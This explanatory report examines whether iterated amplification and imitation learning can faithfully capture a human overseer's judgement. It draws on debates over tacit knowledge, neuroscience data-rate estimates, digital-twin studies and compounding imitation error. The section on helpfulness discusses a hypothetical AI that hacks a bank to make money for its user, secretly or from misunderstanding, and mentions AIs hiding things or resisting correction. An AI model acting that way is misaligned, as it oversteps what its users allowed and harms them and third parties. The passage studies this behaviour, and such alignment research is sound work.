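Saunders thinks that humans work out how to reason explicitly and the AI learns from that explicit reasoning, so it is misleading to say that an AI trained in this way learns to reason from humans. The humans would have to do much of this work in advance, including deciding how to divide up philosophical questions that a high-bandwidth overseer could think about when they came up. He warns that people may find the scheme plausible because they picture the high-bandwidth version, and then treat Christiano's confidence as further support, even though that confidence is mainly about the low-bandwidth version.

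Small inputs make it possible to record and check the whole dataset, but they may do so by leaving out the human judgement the dataset is meant to capture.

### The translator who sees one word at a time

Wei Dai won $5,000, the largest award in Christiano's contest, for developing this worry. He starts with a translator who has become good at translating French into English by reading a great many French sentences alongside their English versions. She cannot explain how she does it. She can only read a sentence and see what English comes to mind.

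Suppose that no copy of the translator may see a whole sentence. One copy looks at the third word and another at the seventh. Each can say what her own word might mean, but none can translate the way she does when she reads the whole sentence. Christiano accepts this, and expects the translation to get worse as the pieces get smaller, until the group knows no French at all and can only recommend a dictionary.

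This is tacit knowledge, which a person can use on a whole task but cannot state or divide into steps. Dai argues that much more than translation depends on it.

1. A person can use some of her skills only when she faces an input of the kind she learned them on.
2. Small pieces of a task are not inputs of that kind.
3. So a group whose members see only small pieces cannot use those skills.
4. Understanding what somebody means, knowing how to do a job well and knowing how to be helpful are probably skills of this sort.
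5. So the group will be poor at all three.

The dispute is over premise 4. Dai points out that sentences often have two meanings, and that someone with a shallow grasp of the language won't notice the second. The group would take requests too literally without knowing it had misread them. He thinks being helpful requires a person to build up a picture of the user, guess what the user would object to, and balance the request against the user's wider interests while leaving the user in control. People do this all the time, but few could write down how they do it.

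Another participant in the discussion gave the example of an awkward friend who brings slips of paper with clever replies on dates and reads from them when he is stuck. Telling him to stop is much easier than explaining what is wrong with the slips in a way that would also prevent his next mistake, because most people have never had to put it into words. Christiano replied that such examples may show that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but not that an AI must learn to represent the world as people do to be safe.

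When he announced the contest, he had himself listed problems that might "totally kill" his approach. One was that some important parts of thinking might be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to divide safely.

### Learning the skill again

Christiano's main reply is that he hopes the group can draw on outside expertise. The group doesn't need the translator's knowledge of French if it can study dictionaries and large collections of translated sentences, or ask human translators, and keep what it learns in its notes.

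Dai's first objection is that if the group can do little more than follow instructions literally, it isn't clear why anyone should use it to learn French rather than train an ordinary machine-learning system on the translated sentences. The second is that asking human experts brings back the original problem. If the group sends whole problems to an outside translator, an attack may corrupt her, and the group will then learn from her corrupted answers. If it sends her only small pieces, her tacit knowledge is as useless as before. This second objection seems hard to avoid where the knowledge exists only in people's heads. It has less force where the outside source is a dictionary, because a question can't corrupt a dictionary.

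Christiano also argued that a group could do more of the translation in small steps than Dai supposed. Dai tested him on a sentence about some undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time", which he chose for its subtle ambiguity. Christiano's procedure tries every place where the sentence could be cut in two. For each cut, one copy lists the likely meanings of the left half and another lists those of the right half. Other copies then work out what each pair of meanings would mean together and how likely anyone would be to say it. This produces one of the sentence's two readings. Christiano said the tree of subtasks would have to go a lot deeper to find the other, and he wasn't sure it could succeed without searching a very large database of usage or checking many similar meanings.

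This group can translate only after it has learned to do linguistics, which is a different and perhaps harder skill. Dai pointed out that the machine-learning systems of 2018 could learn to translate but not to apply linguistics. A group that has to learn the harder skill first may fall behind systems that learn to translate directly. Christiano agreed that his method faces this restriction in general. Language models can now discuss idioms and ambiguity fluently, so the gap between the two skills has narrowed. However, they learned this by training on long passages of text, which is closer to how the translator learned than to meta-execution.

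Correcting errors is another difficulty. If a customer sends back a bad translation made by a neural network, an automatic procedure can work out how much each internal number contributed to the error and adjust them all. A programmer who had written translation software by hand could check whether each part's output made sense. Dai doubted that anyone in the group could do this, since nobody in it sees enough of the sentence to recognise a sensible answer. Saunders suggested starting from the correct translation and asking at each step which subanswer would have to change, though he granted that the designers might have to build the tree with this in mind. Christiano preferred to add the failure to a store of past experience that the group would consult next time.

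### Does helpfulness survive?

Losing French might not matter much, but losing helpfulness would, because the scheme relies on it for safety. Dai imagines asking an AI to make some money. The AI hacks into a bank because it doesn't know enough about its user to realize that the user would object.

Christiano regards this as a lack of competence, and thinks that even a modestly able system would avoid it. He wants the small pieces to preserve something narrower than Dai had assumed. The AI should be trying to help, should not hide things from the user and should not resist correction. An AI could make an honest mistake and still meet this standard, but not if it hacked the bank secretly because it knew the user would stop it. Christiano concedes that a small core of reasoning can't reliably detect ambiguities and errors, but he hopes that the ability to model users and notice ambiguity will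 grow as the group gets larger, provided that the core doesn't start out working against them.

Dai admitted that he had misread Christiano, and Christiano called the criticism reasonable but not decisive. The narrower target answers part of the criticism, since a person can be honest about matters she understands poorly. But a small core that cannot reliably notice ambiguity will sometimes fail to ask the user about it, and an honest system can still do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

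Saunders proposed that a team of researchers could spend a long time preparing the overseer, so that she and her assistants would know how to look for ambiguities. Dai replied that if the preparation were detailed enough to work on tiny inputs, the overseer would only be following a program, as a "human transistor", and the researchers might as well run the program on a computer. Christiano answered that such a program might be far too slow to run directly, and amplification could then turn it into something fast enough to use. He added that even a person restricted to small inputs can express much more than hand-written code, but he thinks the speed advantage is more important, and that advantage doesn't require a person.

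### Judging a picture from a few pixels

Christiano thinks a low-bandwidth overseer could classify images, even though this seems to be another clear case of tacit knowledge, since people recognise a cat without knowing how. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in an image the judge cannot see. One debater might say that it is a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believes that the honest debater can win quite easily, and that a group could follow the same chain of claims from the pixels up to the cat.

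Dai replied that this works only when the judge can say what distinguishes one category from another. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike by small differences in their features, even when they can't describe those differences. In such a case, the debaters would have no list of claims to argue over.

The game has also proved harder to play than Christiano suggests. Someone who tried it with photographs of cats and dogs found only one reliable feature, the shape of the pupil. The player arguing for a cat would draw a tall box around the pupil and the player arguing for a dog would draw a square one, so some pixel had to be in one box and not the other. Whiskers didn't help, because the pictures were full of pale pixels that weren't whiskers. Most of what the judge learned came from the boxes the players drew.

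*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a version with machines, in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When the judge saw six pixels without a debate, it was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 88.9% when two debaters, each defending a different answer, chose the pixels. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

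This is good evidence that a judge can do well with very little of the input if somebody picks the right pieces. But the debaters could see the whole digit, whereas in meta-execution no copy can see the whole of anything. The judge's input also had far more possible values than the 10⁸ that Christiano feels safe with. Six pixels from a 28 × 28 picture, in 16 shades of grey, allow about 5 × 10²¹ combinations of position and shade.

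### Experiments on dividing tasks

Christiano and colleagues directly tested working from small pieces when they tried iterated amplification on five computing tasks. The hand-written algorithm that divided up the questions had no access to the whole problem. In one task, the problem was a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, and a question might be where item 5 ends up after 40 shuffles. The algorithm splits this into steps. The first question is where item 5 is after 20 shuffles. If the answer is position 31, the next question is where an item that starts at position 31 will be after another 20. The model learned all five tasks this way.

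Nothing is lost in these tasks when the pieces are small. A person working out the second 20 shuffles doesn't need to know that the item began at position 5, or why the answer matters. Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that a short program could divide perfectly, so their results cannot show what would happen to a skill like the translator's.

Their trained model took in all the facts about a problem at once, and used the division into subquestions only to produce its training examples. Christiano and colleagues note that it may therefore learn to treat a problem as a whole, which can be much more efficient than solving the parts separately. This could make the model faster than the group it learned from, but would not by itself make it better. If the group's translations are clumsy, a model that learns to reproduce them will translate clumsily too, even if it reads every sentence from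 beginning to end.

They also argue that dividing a task doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. Companies and governments often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting aims, which copies of one model wouldn't have. This argument is persuasive for a high-bandwidth overseer, who can always read the whole sentence herself and ignore unhelpful assistants. A low-bandwidth overseer can't read the whole sentence, so ten copies of her may well do worse than one person who can.

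Experiments with people could show how much this loss matters. When Saunders was writing in 2018, the research organisation Ought was working on "factored cognition", the study of whether people can solve hard problems by dividing them among helpers who each see only a part. In his example, somebody has fifteen minutes to solve a problem from a mathematics textbook and can delegate to others who don't know the subject and have fifteen minutes each. This tests high-bandwidth oversight, since fifteen minutes is enough to read several pages. Saunders reasons that if people fail at it, low-bandwidth oversight will fail too. If they succeed, low-bandwidth oversight would still require dividing each fifteen-minute job into pieces of a few words.

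The choice of tasks to test would matter as much as the size of the pieces. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested that Ought should test creative insight, as when somebody thinks about a problem for months and the solution suddenly comes to them. Nobody can list the steps that led to the solution, or knows how to divide them among helpers. Christiano agreed that creative insight was the same case as translation.

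## How much data it takes to predict a person's judgement

The translator in the previous section can use things she learned from years of reading but couldn't list. To copy anyone's judgement, a model has to pick up whatever that person has learned that affects their answers. Nobody has measured how much that is, but it can't be more than what the person inherited plus everything they have taken in during their life. Neuroscientists have tried to estimate both.

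### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They work out how many different things someone could have done in a given time, counting only the differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, which at five letters a word is ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. How hard she strikes the keys doesn't count, because the text comes out the same.

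Typists may be slow only because their fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister looked at contests that separate perceiving from moving. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he took in about 65 bits at roughly 12 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at nearly 18 bits a second, and the record for memorising strings of zeros and ones at about 5.

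The rate depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), which concerns human speech and animal calls, cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits a second when counting sounds and 13 when counting words. The highest rate in Zheng and Meister's own list is 50 bits a second, for recognising objects in half a second, so the figure of 10 is accurate only to within a factor of about five.

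*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

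Predicting the magistrate's opinion of a tramway doesn't require copying how she keeps her balance on a tram. Unconscious learning would matter more if it also shaped her later opinions. Zheng and Meister reply by pointing to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges across a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and the visual parts of their brains partly rewired to match. Even if they learned the new range perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This reply is weak because a range of angles takes very few bits to describe, whereas a feel for when a witness is lying might take a great many. Zheng and Meister grant that unconscious learning could get round the limit, but they know of no convincing proposal for how it would.

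Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that a faster stream of plans or meanings could lie behind the slow behaviour, though nobody yet knows how large that stream is. Jiang also notes that a short sentence can convey a lot because both speakers share a language, a history and their surroundings. Somebody who has only the sentence lacks that background. A recorded answer may therefore contain very few bits even though it depends on a lot of knowledge.

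### A lifetime in two gigabytes

A person who lives for 80 years and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 57,600 seconds on each of about 29,000 days. At 10 bits a second, she takes in about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or roughly two gigabytes. Zheng and Meister calculate just under four gigabytes for someone who never sleeps and lives to 100. They add at most 0.8 gigabytes for the genome, counting it as if each of its three billion letters had a separate effect on the brain.

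The lifetime table of answers was far larger because it covered every text the magistrate might have read, whereas two gigabytes would record only what she actually took in. If her judgement comes from her genes and her experience, then a few gigabytes, plus a correct account of how brains work, would in principle determine every answer in the table. But knowing that such a short description exists doesn't help anyone work it out from her answers.

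The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits, based on experiments on how much people retained of what they had read or seen. That is about a seventeenth of the lifetime intake, which suggests that most of what people take in either fades or repeats what they already knew. The estimate doesn't show that 10⁹ bits would be enough to reproduce the magistrate's judgement, because Landauer was measuring what people remember, and the way she weighs a lie against a kindness may not be a memory.

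A third figure comes from counting synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 10¹⁴ of them. Zheng and Meister assign 5 bits to each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 50 terabytes. This is some 30,000 times the lifetime intake, but a model wouldn't have to match it, because it measures how much the synapses could store, not how much they do. The brain may, for example, store the same information many times over. The figure is also very uncertain. *Evolution of the human brain* cites an estimate of 1.25 terabytes, a fortieth as much. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) lists evidence that long-term memories may not be stored in synapses. For example, fruit-fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses break down in the process.

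Two gigabytes of data is easy to store but very hard to collect from a person by asking questions. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a million answers would supply at most about one part in 17,000 of the magistrate's lifetime intake. If all of that intake mattered and the model started with no information, she would have to answer at least 17 billion questions. At thirty seconds each, this would take nearly 70,000 years of full-time work. Typing out her thoughts at 10 bits a second would be faster, but it would still take as long as she has lived.

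A finite dataset can therefore capture her judgement only if most of what she has taken in does not affect her answers, or if the model can learn most of it from other people.

### Learning about one person from everyone else

Suppose that 95% of people would hand in an umbrella they found on a train, and a model uses that figure to predict what a magistrate would do. If she says she would hand it in, her answer provides only 0.07 bits of information (−log₂ 0.95), because the model already gave that answer a 95% probability. If she says she would keep it, her answer provides 4.3 bits. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average is about 0.3 bits. A model that can already predict what people generally say has to learn only where she differs from them.

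Her differences may also be correlated. If ten yes-or-no traits determined everyone's answers to a thousand questions, ten well-chosen answers from the magistrate would reveal the other 990, whereas if every answer were independent, she would have to answer all thousand. Much of what she inherited is also common to everyone, since human genomes differ at only a tiny fraction of their sites. A language model trained on text by millions of people can use what it learned from that text to predict her answers before it has any data about her.

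How well a model can predict one person's answers from other people's depends on how strongly answers to different questions are correlated. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) measured this on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Among real people, the average absolute correlation between two questions was only 0.12, and the most important dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in answers. When a language model was given only each person's age, gender, politics and similar facts, its answers had an average correlation of 0.36, and one dimension accounted for 43% of the variation. Its answers made people look much more predictable from such facts than they are. A model can therefore learn a lot about the magistrate from other people's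 answers, but it can also become overconfident about what those answers don't reveal.

### Interviews with a thousand people

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to reduce the data needed to predict slow judgements, like the one the magistrate would reach after a day with the transit plans. The researchers hoped to predict these from many quick answers and a few slow ones. They collected 25,174 judgements from more than 800 people, who made rough numerical estimates or judged whether political statements were true. The task resembled recommending films, where a program fills in the missing entries in a grid of people and items. They tried several algorithms but concluded that their dataset had serious limitations, so the experiment did not settle whether a few slow answers would be enough when combined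 with many quick ones.

Park and colleagues have run the most informative test so far, first published in 2024 and since revised to use Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, starting with their life story. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later. The researchers then gave Claude different amounts of information about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the person's own answer to each survey question, and removed questions that largely repeated other questions or the interview.

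| What the model knew about the person | Survey answers matched | Average error on personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error in games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess the commonest or average answer) | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

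On the survey, the best version of Claude scored 92% of what people scored when they repeated their own answers. Always guessing the most common answer already scores 75% by the same measure. The gap between that guess and people's own consistency is about 20 percentage points, and Claude closed two-thirds of it.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. The magistrate who says yes on seventy mornings out of a hundred will repeat her earlier answer only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always predicted yes would be right 70% of the time. A perfect predictor could therefore score higher than 79.5%, and Claude may be further from perfect than it appears from the table.

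The predictions required little data. An average interview came to 6,491 words, or about 32,000 bits at five bits a word. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, the score fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. About 1,300 words per person were thus enough to score about eight points higher than guessing the most common answer, and the other 5,200 added about two more. If returns keep falling this fast, longer interviews of the same kind won't close the gap. However, combining surveys and interviews scored about three points higher than using either alone, so the two did contribute different information.

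This part of the study tested new questions on people the model already had information about. By Park and colleagues' count, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of these questions and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten, so the questions weren't entirely new in substance. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

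They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers and tested it on the same questions with people it hadn't seen. Given the new people's interviews and survey answers, the model matched 75.2% of their responses, compared with 69.0% without the extra training. Given only their demographic facts, it matched 62.2%, even after training. A thousand other people's answers are of little use unless the model has more than demographic facts about the person it is predicting.

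The economic games, such as one where a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with somebody else, are closer to a new kind of task. Two hours of conversation didn't help here, and the model predicted people no better than guessing the average every time. The participants were fairly consistent, so there was something to predict. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a longer record of what the magistrate says about fairness might not show what she would do with the council's money.

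### The same people in new studies

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) presents a dataset for making digital twins, which are models that answer new questions as a particular person would. For the dataset, 2,058 Americans each answered 500 questions about their personality, opinions, economic choices and reasoning ability, taking 2.42 hours on average. Together they gave about a million answers, as many as the imaginary magistrate gave alone. On questions held back from the same collection, the twins were right 72% of the time, which was 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answer when asked again.

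In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng and colleagues then gave the twins a much harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their responses with those of their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people. The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the humans.

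The 72% is an accuracy and the 0.20 is a correlation, so both could be true of the same twin. If nine people in ten would hand in the umbrella, a twin that always hands it in is right 90% of the time but can't be used to identify who would keep it. A model can score well on accuracy by capturing what people are like in general, but it scores well on correlation only if it can tell them apart. A copy of one magistrate needs that ability when she disagrees with most people.

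Peng and colleagues described five distortions in the twins, and the latest version of Park and colleagues' study tests for them again with a newer model and different people. It confirms that a simulation built from demographic facts barely represents an individual. Such a simulation agreed with the actual person only 61% of the time, but with a simulation given no information about the person 75% of the time. Adding interviews and surveys raised agreement with the person to 73% and lowered agreement with the uninformed simulation to 64%. The added data didn't correct another distortion, a tendency to play economic games more rationally than people do. Training the smaller model on other participants' choices didn't correct it either. The model went from too selfish to too generous, and gave nearly everyone the same answer.

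Richer data about a person therefore seems to fix some failures but not others, though this isn't a strict replication because the questions and the model both changed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which builds twins from surveys that companies and researchers already hold, says that no set of inputs ever fully captures a person and aims for twins that are close enough to be useful. That standard is sensible for market research, where errors about individuals may partly cancel out, but a tree of copies depends on particular answers.

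These tests also leave out most of what the magistrate would have to do in a tree. Random guessing gets 35% of the survey questions right, so a typical question has only about three possible answers. None of the studies tests whether a twin can predict which subquestions its person would raise about a transit plan, or when she would decide she had asked enough.

### Ten million choices

Another approach is to collect less about each person but cover many more tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on a dataset called Psych-101. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, Psych-101 contains over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. That is only about 170 choices per person. Centaur can use what a participant has already done in an experiment to predict their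 next choice, but it mostly learns how people in general behave.

Binz and colleagues mainly tested Centaur on new people doing familiar tasks, by holding back some participants in each experiment from the training data. Centaur predicted their choices better than the same language model without the training, and in nearly every experiment it did better than models that psychologists had designed for that task. The researchers also changed the story around one task, added an option to another, and tried a type of reasoning problem that the training data didn't contain. Centaur still predicted people better than the untrained model. These tests go further than most, although the new tasks were still short laboratory exercises with a few options each.

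Critics doubt that Centaur makes its choices the way people do. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) gave it a memory test in which most people can repeat about seven digits, and it repeated 256. They also got it to produce reaction times of one millisecond, which no person could achieve. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from some of the experiments, or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur still predicted people's choices well on several tasks.

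The second criticism is more damaging to the hope of capturing judgement. If a model can predict the next choice without knowing the task, part of its success comes from patterns in the choices themselves, such as a habit of repeating the last one. These patterns are real features of human behaviour and deserve credit in a prediction contest, but they don't help with a question that comes with no earlier choices. The digit test shows a simpler problem. Centaur agreed closely with people on ten million choices but still departed wildly from human behaviour on an easy task. How a model should behave on inputs missing from its data is a separate question from how many examples it has.

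### Odd questions and unrecorded associations

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Robert French argues that some gaps of this kind would be almost impossible to fill. He imagines a judge who asks the two contestants to rate strange things, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or dry leaves as a hiding place. The judge first puts the questions to a sample of people, then compares their ratings with the contestants' ratings.

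People can answer at once, and their ratings tend to agree. "Flugblogs" sounds heavy and unpleasant to an English speaker, though few could say exactly why. French argued that the answer depends on a vast number of faint associations between words, sounds, smells and physical sensations, which people pick up by living in the world with a human body. Nobody writes down these associations or could list them all. He concluded that a machine that hadn't lived a human life would get enough of the ratings wrong to be identified as a machine.

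French's premise about where the associations come from is open to doubt. Peter Turney replied in 2001 that a program could answer such questions from statistics about which words occur near each other on the web. Faint associations leave traces in what people write, even if nobody sets out to record them. Language models learn from far more text than Turney's program did, so French's examples pose much less of a problem for them than for the programs of 1990.

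French revised his view in *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012). He imagined a record of everything a person had ever read, said, seen and heard, together with similar records for perhaps millions of others. He thought that with enough of this data and good ways to analyse it, a computer might be able to answer his questions after all.

Both versions of the argument concern what people in general would say. Predicting one person's answers is harder, because the faint associations that matter may be unique to that person. The magistrate's rating of trams as a place for a private conversation might depend on an afternoon in 1974 that she never mentioned to anyone. French's record would include that afternoon, but it would have to be enormous. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits a second, so eighty years of waking life comes to some 200 million gigabytes, of which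 she would use perhaps two gigabytes. Nearly all of it would have to be recorded as it happened, because nobody could tell at the time which ten bits in each billion she was noticing, and for someone who has already retired, most of it is lost.

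## Questions missing from the training data

People will keep asking the magistrate new questions, no matter how many of her answers are recorded. Coverage is the extent to which the training queries include, or closely resemble, the queries the model will receive in use. Exact repetition is the easiest part of coverage to measure. Suppose that queries arrive at random from a fixed source, and that each has its own probability p of being next. The missing mass is the total probability of all the queries that did not appear in training, which is also the chance that the next query will be new.

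### Questions she heard only once

We can estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next question is new, from the data we already have. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. We divide the number of questions that occur exactly once in the data by the total number of questions, N. If 50,000 of the magistrate's million questions came up only once, the chance that the next one is new is about 5%.

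This works because a question in the million would have been new to somebody who had seen only the others if and only if it occurs once. The algebra follows the same idea.

1. A query with probability p is absent from N − 1 draws with probability (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. The expected missing mass after N − 1 draws is therefore Σ p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, adding over all queries.
2. The same query occurs exactly once in N draws with probability Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, because it can fall in any of N places and must be absent from the other N − 1.
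3. Adding this over all queries gives the expected number that occur once. Dividing by N gives Σ p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ again.

The Good–Turing estimate is therefore right on average for a dataset with one question fewer, and removing one question from a million makes almost no difference.

Counting only exact matches can make a dataset's coverage look worse than it is. A question about an umbrella left on a bus is new if the data mention only umbrellas left on trains, but any reasonable model will answer both the same way. Researchers could count kinds of question instead, but they would have to decide which differences matter, and they may ignore some that matter to the magistrate whose answers the model imitates.

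The estimate can also make coverage look much better than it is, because it assumes that future questions come from the same source as past ones. The council's question about transit systems came from a different source, so nobody could have predicted it by counting questions about umbrellas and fiancés.

### A long tail of rare questions

More data reduces the missing mass, but often very slowly. Suppose the i-th most common question has probability proportional to i^−1.5, so a few questions are very common and a vast number are rare.

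1. For the probabilities to add up to 1, the i-th question must have a probability of about 0.38 × i^−1.5.
2. After N questions, the magistrate has probably heard those with a probability above 1/N and probably hasn't heard the rest. The boundary falls at a rank proportional to N^(2/3).
3. The combined probability of all questions beyond rank I is proportional to 1/√I. Substituting the boundary for I, the missing mass is proportional to 1/N^(1/3).

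A thousandfold increase in data therefore reduces the missing mass only tenfold. The full sum is about 0.94/N^(1/3), which is 0.94% after a million questions and 0.094% after a billion. The million would include only about 14,000 different questions, and she would have heard about 9,400 of those just once. To reduce the chance of a new question to one in a million, she would have to answer about 8 × 10¹⁷ questions, which would take more than three trillion years of full-time work.

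These figures depend heavily on the exponent. A thousandfold increase in data would cut the missing mass by a factor of about 32 if the exponent were 2, but by less than half if it were 1.1.

A tree of copies can fail if a single row is missing, so it needs much better coverage than a single question does. Suppose a tree contains a thousand subquestions, drawn independently from the distribution with exponent 1.5. After a million recorded answers, about nine of the subquestions would still be missing from the data. Even after a billion, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was missing.

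### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In a conversation, unlike in the cases so far, the queries depend on the model's earlier answers. Suppose a model trained on the magistrate's records chairs a public inquiry into the transit plans and has 1,000 exchanges with witnesses. Early on, it mistakes a contractor's joke for a confession and accuses him of fraud. His lawyers arrive and the other witnesses stop cooperating. The magistrate never accused anybody of fraud over a joke, so her records don't show how to repair the damage.

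Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Here is an informal version of the argument for an inquiry of T exchanges.

1. In the situations that the magistrate's own inquiries reach, the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each exchange.
2. Its first mistake therefore comes at exchange t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹.
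3. In the worst case, the model is then lost and gets everything wrong until the end, which is T − t + 1 exchanges.
4. The expected number of lost exchanges is the sum of ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹(T − t + 1) over all t from 1 to T. This is at most εT², and it obviously can't exceed T.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound εT² is 1,000 lost exchanges, which is the whole inquiry. The exact expected loss is about 368 exchanges. For an inquiry of 100 exchanges it is about 5, so making the inquiry ten times longer makes the loss about 75 times larger. If each mistake spoiled only its own exchange, the expected loss over 1,000 exchanges would be εT = 1.

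### DAgger

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows when the smaller figure applies. If the model handles the first k exchanges and the magistrate handles the rest, raising k by one replaces one of her exchanges with one of the model's. This does harm only if the model gets that exchange wrong, and the harm is then at most u, the most that a single wrong step can do if she takes over straight afterwards. Raising k from 0 to T therefore adds at most uεT to the total harm.

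If the magistrate could smooth over any insult within five exchanges, u and the expected loss over the whole inquiry would both be about 5. If nobody could repair the damage, u could be as large as T, and the expected loss could again be as large as εT².

However, ε is now the model's error rate in situations that the model itself brings about, and records of the magistrate's own inquiries don't include those situations. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to collect them.

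1. Record the magistrate and train a model on her answers.
2. Let the model run some inquiries, and save every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the magistrate what she would do in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier ones, train a new model on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the designer keeps the version that does best in testing. With this method, the magistrate would have to say what to do after accusing a contractor over a joke. Her answer, presumably to apologize promptly, would enter the dataset even though she would never have needed it herself. Ross and colleagues tried the method on a racing game, where a human gave the demonstrations, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. It beat earlier methods on both.

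DAgger can take a lot of the demonstrator's time. When each round includes only a few runs, the guarantee needs a number of rounds proportional to T², though Ross and colleagues think a sharper analysis might reduce this to roughly T. If T is 1,000 and we ignore constant factors, the T² bound means a million rounds, which would give the magistrate a billion situations to judge, or about four thousand years of work. The lower bound would mean a thousand rounds and a million situations, or about four years. These are worst-case figures, and the magistrate may have far fewer situations to judge in practice. The method also requires letting an unreliable model act and make mistakes, which is fine in a racing game but less acceptable in an inquiry with real contractors.

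### Does error have to grow with length?

Ross and Bagnell's example shows that εT² can occur, but leaves open whether it must. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, point out that cloning gets that example exactly right after a single demonstration. They asked what the best possible method could achieve with n recorded conversations of T steps each, if there are S possible situations and what the demonstrator does in one reveals nothing about what they do in the others.

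In the worst case, the loss is about ST²/n. Plain cloning achieves this when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. No method can do better in general, even one that questions the demonstrator as it learns. With a hundred situations (S) and a thousand steps (T), keeping the expected loss below ten steps would take around ten million recorded conversations (n), again ignoring constants. If the learner already knew how each action changes the situation, about 300,000 would be enough.

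The proof connects this problem with the missing mass. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a model which copies the demonstrator wherever it can does worse than the demonstrator only in conversations that reach a situation absent from the data. If such a situation comes up early and the model makes a wrong move that can't be undone, it also does badly for the rest of the conversation.

This pessimistic result rests on the strong assumption that situations have nothing in common. A language model uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns from the tenth exchange also affects how it handles the five-hundredth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studied learners of this kind and found that ordinary cloning with the logarithmic loss need not get worse as length increases.

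Their central idea is that the model and the magistrate have exactly the same conversation until the first point at which they would act differently. The chance that they differ somewhere is therefore the same whether we follow her conversations or the model's, and data about hers tell us about the model's too. If each conversation receives a total score between 0 and R, the model's expected shortfall is at most R times that chance. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that

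shortfall ≤ 8R ln(2M/δ)/n

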